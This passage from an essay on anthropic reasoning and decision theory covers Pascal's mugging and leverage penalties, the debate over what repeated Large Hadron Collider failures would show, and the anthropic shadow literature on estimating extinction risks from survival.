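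Mowshowitz uses this to explain why he wouldn't pay Pascal's mugger, even though he thinks the mugger's chance of being honest is far higher than five in a googolplex. Paying because of a mere claim would reward anyone who makes one. He suggests treating two enormous numbers alike if the only evidence for either is that someone said it. One reader replied that this can't be enough for a person who values every life equally without limit, because even a tiny chance of saving a googolplex lives outweighs any amount of money lost to liars. Mowshowitz answered that people in the mugger's other worlds would be making the same decision, so a habit of paying would do harm there too. That may be right, but the refusal then depends on guesses about those worlds. The incentive argument is much more secure if utility has a limit.

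### When the improbable has happened

Once a man sees that the machine has had its one-in-a-billion failure, the whole million dollars is at stake for him. The tenth of a cent was an average over all the situations he might have been in, and he now knows he is in one of the rarest.

His policy may still have been a good one, just as someone may be right not to insure a car against meteorites even if one then hits it. But once the machine fails, he has no reason to keep reasoning roughly. The policy has already saved him a cent's worth of planning, and another cent's worth of thought might now save him a million dollars.

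His position differs from that of the resolute chooser, who had to toss a dangerous coin because an earlier plan required it. When behavior in the improbable world has no effect elsewhere, the policy that looks best in advance already includes thinking carefully if the machine fails. The two points of view conflict only in cases like the cashier's, where a reputation for refusing protects her in the weeks when nobody comes.

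The policy is harder to justify when one person chooses it and another suffers the consequences. An engineer may reasonably leave a one-in-a-billion fault out of the operating manual, but the operator who meets that fault doesn't benefit from the time the engineer saved. The engineer could at least explain how to recognize that something has gone wrong and how to stop the machine, which would also help in many other failures.

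### The man who could not be convinced

A person can start thinking carefully in an improbable world only if he can recognize it. A prior of one in a billion allows this, because enough evidence can overcome it. In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky imagines a man whose prior is too low for evidence to overcome. A stranger asks him for five dollars and promises to use his power over simulated worlds to save a googolplex lives. The man refuses, because he thinks the chance that the stranger will keep the promise is less than one in a googolplex.

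The stranger then tears open the sky. People scream in the next street, and a giant image of the stranger appears with his finger near a button. The man still refuses. He admits that there is a hole in the sky and that the stranger may well control the simulation, but he remains absolutely certain that the promise to save so many lives is a lie. "I'm forbidden a priori to believe I can ever do that much good," he says.

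His arithmetic is correct. He needs only a hundred bits of evidence to believe in one exact sequence of a hundred coin tosses, and he can get them by watching the coin. He would need more than a googol bits to overcome odds of one to a googolplex, which is more than his senses could take in over a lifetime. It would always be more likely that his neurons had rearranged themselves by chance to produce the same experience, so although his prior is not zero, no evidence he could receive would overcome it.

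The same prior would interfere with ordinary science. A few days later, a colleague shows the man some simple equations that explain dark energy and fit all the telescope data. He calculates that, if the equations are true, future people could use dark energy to support about a googolplex lives. People alive today could prevent that future by destroying themselves, so the equations would give them influence over a googolplex people. He therefore rejects the equations.

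### A penalty for leverage

Pascal could keep his wallet if his credence in the mugger's promise fell as fast as the promised payoff grew, but such a steep fall was difficult to justify. The economist Robin Hanson suggested a justification, which Yudkowsky calls a leverage penalty. If the fate of N people depends on one person's decision, very few people can be in that person's position, so someone picked at random from everyone who exists has a chance of roughly one in N, or a small multiple of that, of being in it. A person's prior for "I alone can save N people" should therefore be no higher than about 1/N. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, an essay on gwern.net, similarly proposes a prior that falls in proportion to the promised payoff, to limit how much the mugger's victim can lose.

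Yudkowsky adds a complexity penalty because otherwise the infinitely many possible promises, each worth about one life, would still add up to infinity.

The penalty need not make people doubt that their actions matter. Yudkowsky supposes that the reachable universe could one day support 10⁸⁰ centuries of life, and that its future depends on the hundred billion people who have lived on Earth so far. The penalty then gives anyone a prior probability of about one in 10⁶⁸ of being one of those people. Overcoming that prior takes only about 226 bits of evidence. Human eyes send the brain about a million bits per second, so looking around a room provides enough evidence if one takes what one sees at face value.

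The difficulty arises when N is a number like a googolplex. Suppose the hole in the sky is a billion times likelier if the stranger is telling the truth. The man's credence rises from 1/N to a billion divided by N, and multiplying by N lives gives an expected benefit of a billion lives. So he should hand over the five dollars after all, and he would do the same for any larger N, because his decision now depends only on the strength of the evidence. This is more sensible than refusing, but he pays while almost certain that the stranger is lying. Yudkowsky finds the reasoning suspiciously clever, although he knows of no better prior. Mowshowitz calls the penalty "a crude hack", because it changes what people believe in order to fix a problem in how they decide.

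Judging policies ex ante creates another difficulty. Imagine a world with a trillion copies of the man, where the stranger will approach one copy and kill all the others if that copy refuses to pay. The penalty lowers the probability that any particular copy is the one approached, since that would be a remarkable coincidence. But it gives no reason to lower the probability of the world itself, because the stranger is bound to approach somebody there. If all the copies follow the same policy, choosing it in advance settles the fate of nearly a trillion people in that world.

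Yudkowsky would prefer to respond to the torn sky by reconsidering his prior. If he had given a hypothesis odds of one to a quadrillion and then saw evidence favoring it by a billion to one, Bayes' rule would put its probability at about one in a million. He would instead conclude that his original odds were wrong or that the evidence was weaker than it looked, because a person with accurate priors should almost never see such strong evidence for something so improbable that was described in advance. Matolcsi similarly argues that if a voice from a burning bush explained why the world is just and full of miracles, it would be strange to walk away because one had already decided to care only about mathematically simple worlds.

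The mugger has a good answer. Suppose the man thinks there is a one-in-a-billion chance of seeing the sky open, and would give the promise a 1% chance if he saw it. Then he should already give the promise at least one chance in a hundred billion. With a googolplex lives at stake, that is more than enough reason to pay at once. Yudkowsky accepts that refusing is incoherent, but attributes this to limited computing power. He compares it to a person who gives a theorem a 50% chance of being true and raises this to 91% when someone points out a simple proof. The comparison is weak, because the man has already imagined the open sky and worked out what he would believe, so he has no computing left to do.

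The limit on utility that let Pascal refuse his mugger is a simpler solution. If the man would never pay more than $500 billion for any outcome, however good, a one-in-a-hundred-billion chance of it is worth at most five dollars to him. He can then refuse the stranger on an ordinary day and still have a prior that lets him change his mind if he sees strong evidence, such as the sky opening.

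## What repeated failures of a dangerous machine would show

A mistake that affects only a one-in-a-billion world does almost no expected harm. But few people have a separate rule for every world. They use the same general reasoning in many cases, and if it misleads them in an absurdly improbable one, it may also mislead them in likely ones, where the mistake is harder to notice. This is a good reason to work through cases that nobody expects to face, and a debate about a particle collider shows how informative that can be.

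The Large Hadron Collider, near Geneva, broke down in September 2008, before it had produced any collisions. Some people had feared that the collisions would destroy the Earth, for example by creating a black hole. APS Physics reports that physicists who reviewed these dangers had excluded them. After the breakdown, many people commented online that they should have expected to see the collider fail, because if it had worked, nobody would be alive to talk about it.

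Hans Moravec had suggested the idea about twenty years earlier in his 1988 book *Mind Children*, according to the Uehiro Centre's *If God hates the Higgs boson, we can build paradise on Earth*. He wrote that if something stopped a particle accelerator from running every time anyone tried to start it, this might be a sign that a working accelerator would wipe out the Earth.

### Thirteen failures, or thirty

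In *How Many LHC Failures Is Too Many?* (2008), Yudkowsky asked his readers how many times the collider would have to fail (10, 20 or 50?) before they took this explanation seriously. He wanted to measure how improbable they really thought the danger was, and wasn't worried about the collider himself. He had learned the exercise from the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who asked how many heads in a row someone would need to see before believing that a coin is fixed.

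Suppose a coin is either fair or two-headed. Each flip that lands heads doubles the odds that it is two-headed. Someone who would think the two equally probable after ten heads in a row has a prior of about one in a thousand for the two-headed coin, and someone who would need twenty has a prior of about one in a million. Yudkowsky later called this way of estimating a prior the method of "imaginary updates". It is useful because hardly anyone can tell by introspection whether they think a danger has a one in a million or a one in a trillion chance, but most people have some idea of how much evidence would change their minds.

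Z. M. Davis, one of the readers, calculated that thirteen failures in a row would make it more likely than not that the collider is deadly. Davis started with odds of one to a billion that a working collider would destroy the world, and assumed that such delicate equipment would fail one time in five if it was safe. If it was deadly, Davis put the probability of observing a failure at nearly 1, because nobody would survive to observe anything else. Each failure then multiplies the odds of danger by 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5. Twelve failures multiply them by about 244 million, and thirteen by about 1.22 billion, which raises them above even.

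Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford, set the threshold at about 30 failures. He allowed for some chance of foul play and required the failures to have unrelated causes, so that a single persistent fault could not explain them all. He later put the chance that anything was wrong with the collider beyond "recalcitrant hardware" at about two in a billion. With that prior, Davis's method gives a threshold of 13 failures if a safe collider fails one time in five, and 29 if it fails half the time.

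### What the calculation left out

The commenter simon2 objected that no number of failures should affect the probability that a working collider would destroy the Earth. If bad wiring stops the collider one time in five, it does so whether or not the collisions would have been deadly. The following table applies Davis's numbers to ten billion possible worlds.

| | Collider fails | Collider works |
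|---|---|---|
| Collisions are deadly | 2 | 8 (everyone dies) |
| Collisions are safe | 1,999,999,998 | 7,999,999,992 |

Before the launch, ten of the ten billion worlds have a deadly collider, which is one in a billion. After a failure, people know that they are in one of the two billion worlds in the left-hand column. Two of those have a deadly collider, which is still one in a billion. A second failure would reduce both numbers in that column to a fifth, and so would a third, but the proportion would never change. In terms of the odds ratio rule,

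posterior odds = prior odds × (0.2 ÷ 0.2) = prior odds.

Davis's likelihood of nearly 1 is the probability of a failure if the collider is deadly and someone has survived, so the prior has to take survival into account too. Of the ten billion worlds, 9,999,999,992 have survivors, and only two of these have a deadly collider. Survival alone therefore lowers the odds of danger from one in a billion to about one in five billion. Learning that the collider failed then multiplies the odds by five, back to one in a billion. Davis counted only the second change, which simon2 criticized as conditioning on survival in some terms but not others.

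To show that people should be surprised by their own survival, simon2 imagined a person who uses a machine a thousand times, though it kills its user half the time. There is a one in a googol (10¹⁰⁰) chance that the machine is broken in a way that never kills anyone but always makes it seem to have worked normally. The chance of surviving a thousand uses of a working machine is one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 10³⁰¹. A survivor should therefore be practically certain that the machine is broken. People who think "of course I survived, or I wouldn't be here to wonder about it" will miss this.

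The objection assumes that failures are equally probable whether or not the machine is deadly, and simon2 accepted that this might be false. An unknown law of physics might both damage the collider and make its collisions deadly. If a deadly collider would fail 30% of the time and a safe one 20%, each failure multiplies the odds of danger by 1.5. Thirteen failures multiply them by about 195, which raises one in a billion to about one in five million. This evidence comes from the physical connection between the failures and the collisions' effect, so it would be just as strong if that effect were to turn the sky green instead of killing everyone.

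The physicists Holger Nielsen and Masao Ninomiya proposed that influences from the future prevent accelerators from producing large numbers of Higgs bosons, in which case failures really would be more probable. To test this, the laboratory could draw a card from a deck with 100 million hearts and one spade, and agree not to run the collider at full energy if the spade came up. Drawing the spade would be very improbable under ordinary physics but not under their theory, so it would be strong evidence for the theory. It would not be evidence that the collider was deadly, because that wouldn't affect which card someone draws. But by Davis's method it would also be evidence of danger, because if the collider were deadly, only people who drew the spade would survive.

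### Reasoning as a random observer

Another commenter, Benya Fallenstein, found it frightening to have made the same mistake while feeling sure of the reasoning, and devised a case that separates the two ways of thinking. Guards have locked up 10,000 people. Every morning they take away nine-tenths of the remaining prisoners, chosen at random. Some prisoners think the guards free the people they take, and others think the guards shoot them. On the fourth morning, one prisoner is left. If the guards shot the others, every survivor is still in prison, whereas if they freed them, only one survivor in 10,000 is. Should the last prisoner conclude that the others are dead?

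Fallenstein thought not, because the prisoner had a one-in-10,000 chance of being the last one left in either case. Allan Crossman, who had defended the argument that failures are evidence of danger, said he wasn't sure. He thought someone who already believed in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome happens in some branch of reality, might be right to conclude that the others were dead.

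A prisoner who does draw this conclusion is relying on the self-sampling assumption, under which you reason as if you were picked at random from the observers in the actual world. Under the main alternative, the self-indication assumption, you reason as if worlds were more probable because they have more observers. Davis's calculation is correct for someone who accepts the first assumption but not the second, provided that there are many copies of the Earth.

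Suppose there are 100 such copies, each with its own collider. If the collisions are deadly, people survive only on the 20 Earths where the collider fails. If the collisions are safe, people survive on all 100, but the collider still fails on only 20. A randomly chosen survivor is certain to have seen a failure in the first case and has a 20% chance of having seen one in the second. With self-sampling, a failure multiplies the odds of danger by five, as Davis assumed. With self-indication, the odds of safety start out five times higher because the safe case has five times as many survivors, so the two factors cancel out.

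Self-sampling on its own makes the answer depend on beings who have nothing to do with the collider, as simon2 pointed out. If there are also 9,900 planets of aliens whom no collider can harm, a randomly chosen observer has a 20 in 9,920 chance of having seen the collider fail if the collisions are deadly, and a 20 in 10,000 chance if they are safe. A failure then raises the odds of danger by less than 1%, instead of multiplying them by five. Even thirteen failures, which would be overwhelming evidence of danger in an otherwise empty universe, would be almost no evidence if there were this many aliens.

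Yudkowsky noticed another oddity. The September breakdown could not count as evidence of danger until a few weeks later, when the collisions would otherwise have begun, so it seemed that people could foresee a change in their credence without being entitled to make it at once. On the 100 Earths, nobody has died before the collisions begin, so until then self-sampling gives no reason to suspect danger. When the launch date comes, people on an Earth with a broken collider must become more worried, although the only thing that may have changed is whether people on the other Earths are still alive. *Not Even Evidence* turns this into a general objection to self-sampling, which is that a method of reasoning cannot be right if it lets distant events change a person's credences faster than light could bring the news.

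Self-indication has its own drawback. It gives people a reason to believe in a huge universe merely because they exist. Bostrom illustrated this with a "presumptuous philosopher" who claims to know how large the universe is before physicists have done their experiment. Fallenstein replied that self-sampling alone leads to very similar claims.

The economist Robin Hanson first thought that, given a prior, Bayes' rule made it straightforward to decide how much to attribute the failures to a selection effect. After reading the comments, he said that simon2 and Fallenstein had persuaded him. He had already accepted self-indication, and he took their argument as further support for it. Yudkowsky kept using self-sampling alone. He wrote, "I know it's wrong," but he knew of nothing better.

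This position is hard to hold consistently. If people can learn nothing from their survival about whether the collider is deadly, then by Bayes' rule they must consider survival equally probable whether or not it is deadly. As simon2 argued, anyone who treats failures as evidence of danger in this way has no reason to mind the danger. A defender could answer that what people should expect to see is separate from how much they should care about worlds where they die. But the defender could then no longer make decisions just by multiplying the probabilities they use for predictions by the value of each outcome.

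Yudkowsky's essay ended by asking whether, if the collider had failed a hundred times in a row, people should keep it ready and try to run it only after an event such as nuclear terrorism or a global economic crash. The survivors would then find themselves only in worlds where no such disaster had happened, or where the collider had failed again. Yvain, another commenter, imagined ten branches of reality, with a terrorist attack in one of them. Running the collider there would kill everyone in that branch and leave the people in the other nine no better off. Hanson said that even if he were sure some version of him would always survive somewhere, he wouldn't want to kill most of the others.

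### A hidden coin and a gun

Nesov's *No Anthropic Evidence* replaces the collider with a game that requires a decision. Someone tosses a coin, hides the result, and loads a gun only if the coin landed tails. In each round, the player can toss another coin or quit. If the player's coin lands heads, the game goes on. If it lands tails, the gun is triggered, which kills the player if it is loaded and lets the player go free if it is not. A player who quits has a 75% chance of being shot on the way out, whatever the hidden coin shows. Suppose the player has tossed 1,000 heads in a row. Is it better to quit or go on?

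The first round has only four possible results, each with a probability of 25%. This is a reason to doubt that only a loaded gun could explain such a run, even though a player with a loaded gun could not have seen anything else. If the gun were loaded, going on would mean almost certain death, and a 75% chance of death would be better.

| Hidden coin | Player's coin | What happens |
|---|---|---|
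| Heads (gun empty) | Heads | The game goes on |
| Heads (gun empty) | Tails | The player goes free |
| Tails (gun loaded) | Heads | The game goes on |
| Tails (gun loaded) | Tails | The player dies |

If the player's coin lands heads, the first and third rows remain and are equally probable, so the chance that the gun is loaded is still 50%. The same reasoning applies after every later round. Going on therefore carries at most a 50% chance of death, while quitting carries a 75% chance, so the player should go on.

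Getting this wrong only after 1,000 heads would add almost nothing to a player's risk of death at the start of the game, because the chance of tossing 1,000 heads in a row is about one in 10³⁰¹. By the standards of the previous section, that mistake seems harmless. It is easy to see in such an extreme case, but the same reasoning causes deaths after much shorter runs. If each heads doubles the odds that the gun is loaded, the player will put the probability at two-thirds after one heads and at four-fifths after two. Since four-fifths is more than 75%, the player will quit after two heads. One player in four gets that far, and quitting raises their chance of death from 50% to 75%. Under this policy, a player's overall chance of death is 56.25%, compared with 50% for playing on, which is one extra death for every sixteen players.

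Some of Nesov's readers disagreed. One accepted his answer for ordinary coins, but not when a hidden coin lands the same way in every branch of reality and quantum tosses then split the player into branches. He compared a player who has seen two heads to someone who receives a slip of paper. If the hidden coin landed tails, the only slip says "HH". If it landed heads, the person draws one of four slips at random, marked "HH", "HT", "TH" and "TT". A person who finds "HH" should think there is a four-fifths chance that the hidden coin landed tails.

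The arithmetic is right, but the comparison leaves out the players who died. With a loaded gun, the player dies within two tosses in three of the four branches. If the tails pile also had four slips, three of them blank, "HH" would be equally probable from either pile. Leaving out the blank slips amounts to self-sampling and leads to quitting after two heads.

A second kind of disagreement applies whatever the probability that the gun is loaded. Suppose again that the player splits into branches and the gun is loaded in all of them or in none. Playing on will kill nearly every copy of the player if the gun is loaded and none if it is empty. Quitting after the first heads would leave one-eighth of the copies alive if the gun is loaded and five-eighths if it is empty. Someone who wants as many copies as possible to survive should play on. But someone who thinks each halving of the number of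 surviving copies is equally bad should quit after the first heads, because they want above all to avoid losing nearly every copy.

One reader suggested that people who feel that a run of heads is evidence of danger may really have a preference of this kind. If so, they can keep a credence of 50% and still quit. The preference would not justify Davis's calculation, which was about what to believe. The preference also makes sense only for people who think their other copies exist and who care how many are left.

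### If a million failures would be convincing

Hardly anyone could watch the collider fail a million times and remain unmoved. If a million failures would be convincing, the argument goes, then each one must count for something, since a long series of worthless pieces of evidence is also worthless. A million failures would bring a prior of one in a billion to even odds if each raised the odds by only about 0.002%. A single failure would therefore hardly matter, but it would still count as evidence.

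A commenter in *[SEQ RERUN] How Many LHC Failures Is Too Many?*, a 2012 discussion of Yudkowsky's essay, gave a strong version of this argument. The collider was working normally by then, but the commenter imagined people who had tried to run such machines for 1,000 years. They understand the machines perfectly and can carry out some experiments, but something breaks whenever they attempt one particular kind. The complexity of the equipment would then no longer be a believable explanation for the failures.

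The weak point is the step from "this cannot be chance" to "the machine must be deadly". An enormous run of accidental failures is no more probable if the machine is deadly than if it is safe, so people who saw one would become more confident in other explanations instead. For example, another reader of the original essay said that after 1,000 failures, he would conclude that he did not understand how scientists get funding.

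Sabotage is a more serious explanation. A commenter called Alejandro thought a secret group was more likely to sabotage the collider to save the world than the collider was to destroy it. Suppose the prior probability of saboteurs, or of a hidden design flaw that stops every launch, is one in a million. Another possible explanation is a mysterious protector that stops only deadly machines. If the chance that such a protector exists is one in a trillion, the chance that it exists and the collider is deadly is one in 10²¹. The table shows how thirteen failures would change the relative weight of each explanation.

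| Explanation | Prior probability | Chance of failure at each launch | Weight after 13 failures, relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe collider, ordinary accidents | nearly 1 | 1 in 5 | 1 |
| Deadly collider, ordinary accidents | 1 in a billion | 1 in 5 | 1 in a billion |
| Sabotage or hidden flaw | 1 in a million | 1 | about 1,220 |
| Deadly collider with a protector | 1 in 10²¹ | 1 | about 1 in 800 billion |

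Sabotage or a hidden flaw is now more than 99.9% probable, while the failures have not made a deadly collider that failed only by chance any more probable relative to a safe one. Even if we accept Davis's likelihood of 1 for a deadly collider, the danger can never become more than about a thousandth as probable as sabotage, because both explanations then predict every failure equally well.

Better security and engineering would weaken this reply, as the commenter with the 1,000-year example intended. If investigators kept ruling out saboteurs and design flaws, the protector in the last row would eventually become the most probable explanation. Participants in this debate call such a protector an "anthropic angel". A failure is slight evidence for an angel, and very slight evidence that the collider is deadly, because an angel that acts only against deadly machines would make failures more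 likely if the collider were deadly. simon2 had allowed for this kind of exception.

But an anthropic angel gives people little reason to leave the collider off. The more often it has stopped the launch, the more confident they can be that it will do so again. They should fear the next launch only if they have reason to think the protection is about to end, and a long run of failures is not such a reason. The same is true of Nesov's game. A player who has tossed 1,000 heads should strongly suspect that the coin has two heads, in which case the player can safely keep tossing even if the gun is loaded.

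## Whether having survived is evidence that a risk is low

People who watch a collider break down repeatedly learn almost nothing about whether its collisions would be deadly, but according to simon2, they would learn a great deal from running it and surviving. The same issue affects estimates of the danger from asteroids and supervolcanoes. Scientists base these partly on how often such disasters have happened, but nobody could study a past in which one of them killed everybody. A long history without such a fatal disaster may show that they are rare, or only that anyone studying the history had to be a survivor.

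### Four billion years of luck

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) argued in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* that life's survival on Earth for nearly four billion years does not show that sterilizing disasters are extremely rare. Observers always find that their own species has survived until now, however dangerous the universe is. Survival alone, they wrote, does not rule out the possibility that something sterilizes the average region of space every 10,000 years and Earth has just been very lucky. If so, people have no reason to expect the luck to last.

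Some evidence about a risk doesn't depend on anyone's survival. For example, if another planet in the solar system had turned into a black hole, people on Earth might have survived and noticed, but none has. This kind of evidence isn't available for vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a state of lower energy. The collapse would spread at the speed of light, so people couldn't learn that it had destroyed another region before it destroyed them too.

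To estimate how often vacuum decay happens, Tegmark and Bostrom used the date of Earth's formation, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If vacuum decay were frequent, almost all observers would live on planets that formed earlier, because few regions would stay intact long enough for late planets to produce observers. They took an estimate of how many habitable planets form at each time t and multiplied it by e^(−t/τ), the probability that a region is still intact, where τ is the typical time before decay. If τ is 1.1 billion years, an observer has about one chance in a thousand of living on a planet that formed as late as Earth. They concluded, with 99.9% confidence, that vacuum decay happens at most about once in a billion years.

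Kent objected in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* that Earth's formation date gives no such limit for most other disasters. Hostile robots, for instance, would be more likely to colonize existing planets than to wait aeons for new ones to form. In the longer version of their paper, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent for spotting loopholes and rely on the formation date only for vacuum decay.

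### A bias of five and a half

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) named and formally modelled the problem in *Anthropic Shadow*. The term refers both to past catastrophes that nobody could observe because nobody would have survived them, and to the bias this is said to cause in risk estimates.

Their model has a single period, say a million years. P is the probability of a catastrophe in that period, and Q is the probability that humanity survives one. Their example is an eruption like that of Toba, in Sumatra, which may have reduced humanity to about a thousand people 74,000 years ago. Suppose P is 1/2 and Q is 1/10. Of twenty worlds, ten have an eruption, and people survive in only one of those ten. That leaves eleven worlds with people in them, and in one of the eleven they find an eruption in their past. In general,

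probability of a past catastrophe, given survivors = PQ ÷ (1 − P + PQ).

With these numbers it is 1/11, although the true probability is 1/2, which is 5.5 times as high. The paper calls the ratio of the two, (1 − P + PQ) ÷ Q, the overconfidence parameter, which Ćirković had already used in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007). The ratio grows without limit as Q approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues therefore do not trust the historical record as a basis for estimating the probability of a disaster that is sure to kill everyone.

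They expected the bias to affect any hazard that could have wiped out our ancestors, if scientists understand it poorly and estimate its frequency mainly from traces on Earth. Asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes meet these conditions to some degree. A passing black hole doesn't, because astronomers can estimate that danger from what they know about nearby stars.

The paper also criticized a well-known argument for the safety of colliders. In 1983, Piet Hut and Martin Rees had pointed out that cosmic rays strike the Earth and the Moon with far more energy than any human collider produces, and that both have survived for about 4.5 billion years. Ćirković and colleagues replied that this survival is not reassuring, because no one would be here to notice if such a collision had ever triggered vacuum decay. They found the same error in the Large Hadron Collider's safety report.

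### One eruption in eleven generations

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts that survivors tend to find fewer catastrophes in their past than the true rate would suggest, but denies that they should raise their estimate of the rate to correct for this. In his main example, Earth has one inhabitant per generation. Before each generation there is a probability P of a supervolcanic eruption, and life survives each eruption with probability Q. Jack, who lives after many generations, knows Q but not P. He learns from the geological record what fraction of generations so far were preceded by an eruption. Thomas asks whether Jack should become confident that P is close to that fraction.

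Thomas says he should. The factor of 5.5 comes from asking what survivors would find if P were 1/2. Jack instead has to infer P from what he has found, so he must also consider how probable it was that anyone would survive.

Suppose Jack is in the eleventh generation, Q is 1/10, and the record contains one eruption. He thinks P is either 1/2 or 1/11, and he considered the two equally probable beforehand. The table gives the probability of each part of his evidence.

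| Evidence | If P = 1/2 | If P = 1/11 | Rate it favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life survives all eleven generations | 0.14% | 39.1% | 1/11, by 281 to 1 |
| Exactly one eruption, given that life survives | 38.6% | 9.9% | 1/2, by 3.9 to 1 |
| Both | 0.054% | 3.86% | 1/11, by 72 to 1 |
| Exactly one eruption, whether or not life survives | 0.54% | 38.6% | 1/11, by 72 to 1 |

If Jack takes his survival for granted, a single eruption favors the higher rate, which is the effect Ćirković and colleagues noticed. But survival is far more probable at the lower rate. When he accounts for both facts, the odds are the same as if he had never thought about survival. According to Thomas, people who correct for the anthropic shadow neglect a base rate, like a doctor who looks at a test result and forgets how common the disease is.

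The paper by Ćirković and colleagues contains a more general model that leads to the same answer. It has N occasions for a disaster, each with probability α, and each disaster kills everyone with probability β. If every pair of values for α and β is equally probable beforehand, then after k disasters and no extinction the probability of each pair is proportional to

α^k × (1 − α)^(N − k) × (1 − β)^k.

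Only the last factor contains β, and that factor doesn't contain α. An observer in this model therefore estimates the rate of disasters exactly as someone estimates a coin's chance of heads from k heads in N tosses. After four occasions without a disaster, the average estimate of α falls from 1/2 to 1/6, just as it would after four tails. The bias of 5.5 appears in the one-period model only because that model treats P as known.

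### Why the number of observers drops out

Thomas compares Jack with a man named Jacob, who tosses a coin many times to find out how biased it is. If 40% of a large number of tosses land heads, Jacob should be confident that the chance of heads is close to 40%. Suppose his dog, Gemma, gets excited by portraits and has a 90% chance of barking each time she sees heads, but she never barks. Her silence would suggest that there were few heads if Jacob had not counted them, but he has. Given four heads, the probability of silence is 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000, whether the coin is fair or heavily biased, so Jacob can ignore her silence when he estimates the bias.

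A fatal eruption is like a bark, except that it changes how many people will ever live and would have prevented Jack from existing. These differences might seem important.

Thomas separates them by imagining a parallel series of people on Mars, where there is no danger of extinction. Jill, the Martian of Jack's generation, studies Earth's history. She would have been there to discover a fatal eruption, so nothing is in the anthropic shadow for her. If she concludes that P is close to the observed frequency, it is hard to see why Jack shouldn't do the same. The two can share all their evidence about Earth, including the fact that both of them exist. Jack also knows that he is Jack and not Jill, but that was equally probable whatever the value of P.

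The other difference is more controversial. Suppose Jacob forgets who he is and knows only that he is one of the people in the world. If there are either ten people or a hundred, learning that he is Jacob favors the smaller world by ten to one. So if a coin toss affects how many people exist, he cannot give heads its known chance both before and after learning his name. Thomas holds that Jacob should match the known chance afterwards, since people ordinarily know who they are, and is less concerned with what someone with total amnesia should think. Someone who instead matches the chances under amnesia may reach a different answer for Jill, and therefore for Jack. Thomas's argument depends on this choice, though most people make it without noticing whenever they toss a coin.

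### The net with large holes

Most of the appeal of the anthropic shadow comes from a comparison with fishing. Sarah's net has six-inch holes, so she catches only fish longer than six inches. She has learned nothing about how many smaller fish live in the pond, because she couldn't have caught one. Similarly, Jack couldn't have found a fatal eruption in his past, so perhaps he has learned nothing about fatal eruptions.

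Thomas points out that the comparison assumes, without saying so, that the size of the holes is unrelated to the fish in the pond. Suppose a craftsman designed the net to catch every fish there, and Sarah knows this. She still couldn't have caught a small fish, but the large holes are now good evidence that the pond contains none.

Jack's existence is like the designed net. If every eruption is fatal, anyone in his generation is bound to find a record without eruptions, so checking the record adds no evidence. But the fact that Earth has people in his generation is strong evidence that eruptions are rare. Thomas compares this to seeing a coin land tails a thousand times, after which one should think the chance of heads is close to zero. That estimate is probably slightly too low, because the chance can't be less than zero, but nobody would attribute the error to an anthropic effect.

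The same distinction applies to studies of people. A researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet learns nothing from finding that none of them died of a heart attack at sixty. He would have learned a lot if he had picked ten young people at random and all of them had reached a hundred. Earth fits neither case, since nobody picked it for having survived or drew it at random from a list of young planets. Thomas therefore relies on the calculation instead of either comparison.

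Survivors make a mistake if they assume that other planets are as safe as their own. Suppose that only one planet in a thousand is safe, and that life on all the others dies out before intelligent observers evolve. Every observer will then live on a safe planet and will be right to think it is safe, even though most planets are not.

### Two published estimates

Thomas's argument gives a stronger limit on vacuum decay. About 13.7 billion years have passed since the Big Bang, and the probability of getting through them without decay is e^(−13.7/τ), with τ in billions of years. This probability is below 5% if τ is less than about 4.5 billion years, so survival excludes those values at 95% confidence. Tegmark and Bostrom's method, which avoids using survival as evidence, excludes only values below 2.5 billion years at the same confidence. If Thomas is right, avoiding that evidence was unnecessary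 and weakened their limit, and Hut and Rees could also legitimately cite the age of the Earth and the Moon.

In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (2019), Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall estimated the natural risk of human extinction from the roughly 200,000 years our species has existed. Surviving that long is about a million times more probable if the annual risk is one in 100 million than if it is one in 14,000. But they worried that this evidence could be misleading. If a species needs a very long time before its members can study their own past, anyone who does so will find a long past, however high the risk was.

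To check, they took it as given that humans had at some point become able to study their past, and asked what the remaining evidence showed. In the extreme case where humans have only just reached that stage, no evidence remains, so no extinction rate is better supported than any other. Thomas replies that reaching that stage is itself evidence of a low extinction rate, because a species in great danger would probably have died out first. Counting this evidence restores the factor of a million. People discovered through geology and biology that human evolution took a long time, and he sees no reason to give this discovery less weight because nobody could have found the opposite.

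### The Cold War

The same question arises for disasters that people might cause themselves. Suppose the Cold War had either a 99% or a 10% chance of killing everyone, and the two were equally probable beforehand. For simplicity, suppose also that only one world is inhabited, a billion people lived before the Cold War, and another billion live after it if humanity survives. How probable should someone living afterwards think each of the two chances is?

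The answer is the same under the self-sampling assumption and the self-indication assumption.

| | Self-sampling | Self-indication |
|---|---|---|
| Credence in the 99% risk, before considering when one lives | 50% | 34.7% |
| Chance of living after the Cold War if the risk was 99% | 0.5% | 0.99% |
| Chance of living after the Cold War if the risk was 10% | 45% | 47.4% |
| Credence in the 99% risk for someone living afterwards | 1.1% | 1.1% |

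With self-sampling, a random observer has a 50% chance of living after the Cold War if humanity survives it, and no chance otherwise. The probability of living after the Cold War is therefore 0.5% under the high-risk hypothesis and 45% under the low-risk one, a ratio of 90 to 1 in favor of low risk. With self-indication, the high-risk hypothesis starts out less probable because it implies a smaller expected population, 1.01 billion against 1.9 billion. Living after the Cold War is then weaker evidence for low risk than it is with self-sampling, so the final odds are still 90 to 1. A defender of the anthropic shadow would have kept the probability of each hypothesis at 50%.

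The assumptions disagree if the surviving worlds have different populations. Suppose that 100 billion people will live after the Cold War if the risk was low, but still only one billion if it was high. With self-sampling, someone among the first billion has a credence of about 36% in the high-risk hypothesis, because such an early position is unusual in a world with so many people. With self-indication, the credence is still 1.1%. The self-sampling reasoning is the doomsday argument, which concludes from our early position in history that humanity will end soon. It gives some people a reason to fear the future, but that reason doesn't depend on the absence of past catastrophes.

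### Observers on other planets

In *Against Anthropic Shadow*, Toby Crisford found that the anthropic shadow argument works only if there are many inhabited planets and one takes a very narrow view of which observers one might have been.

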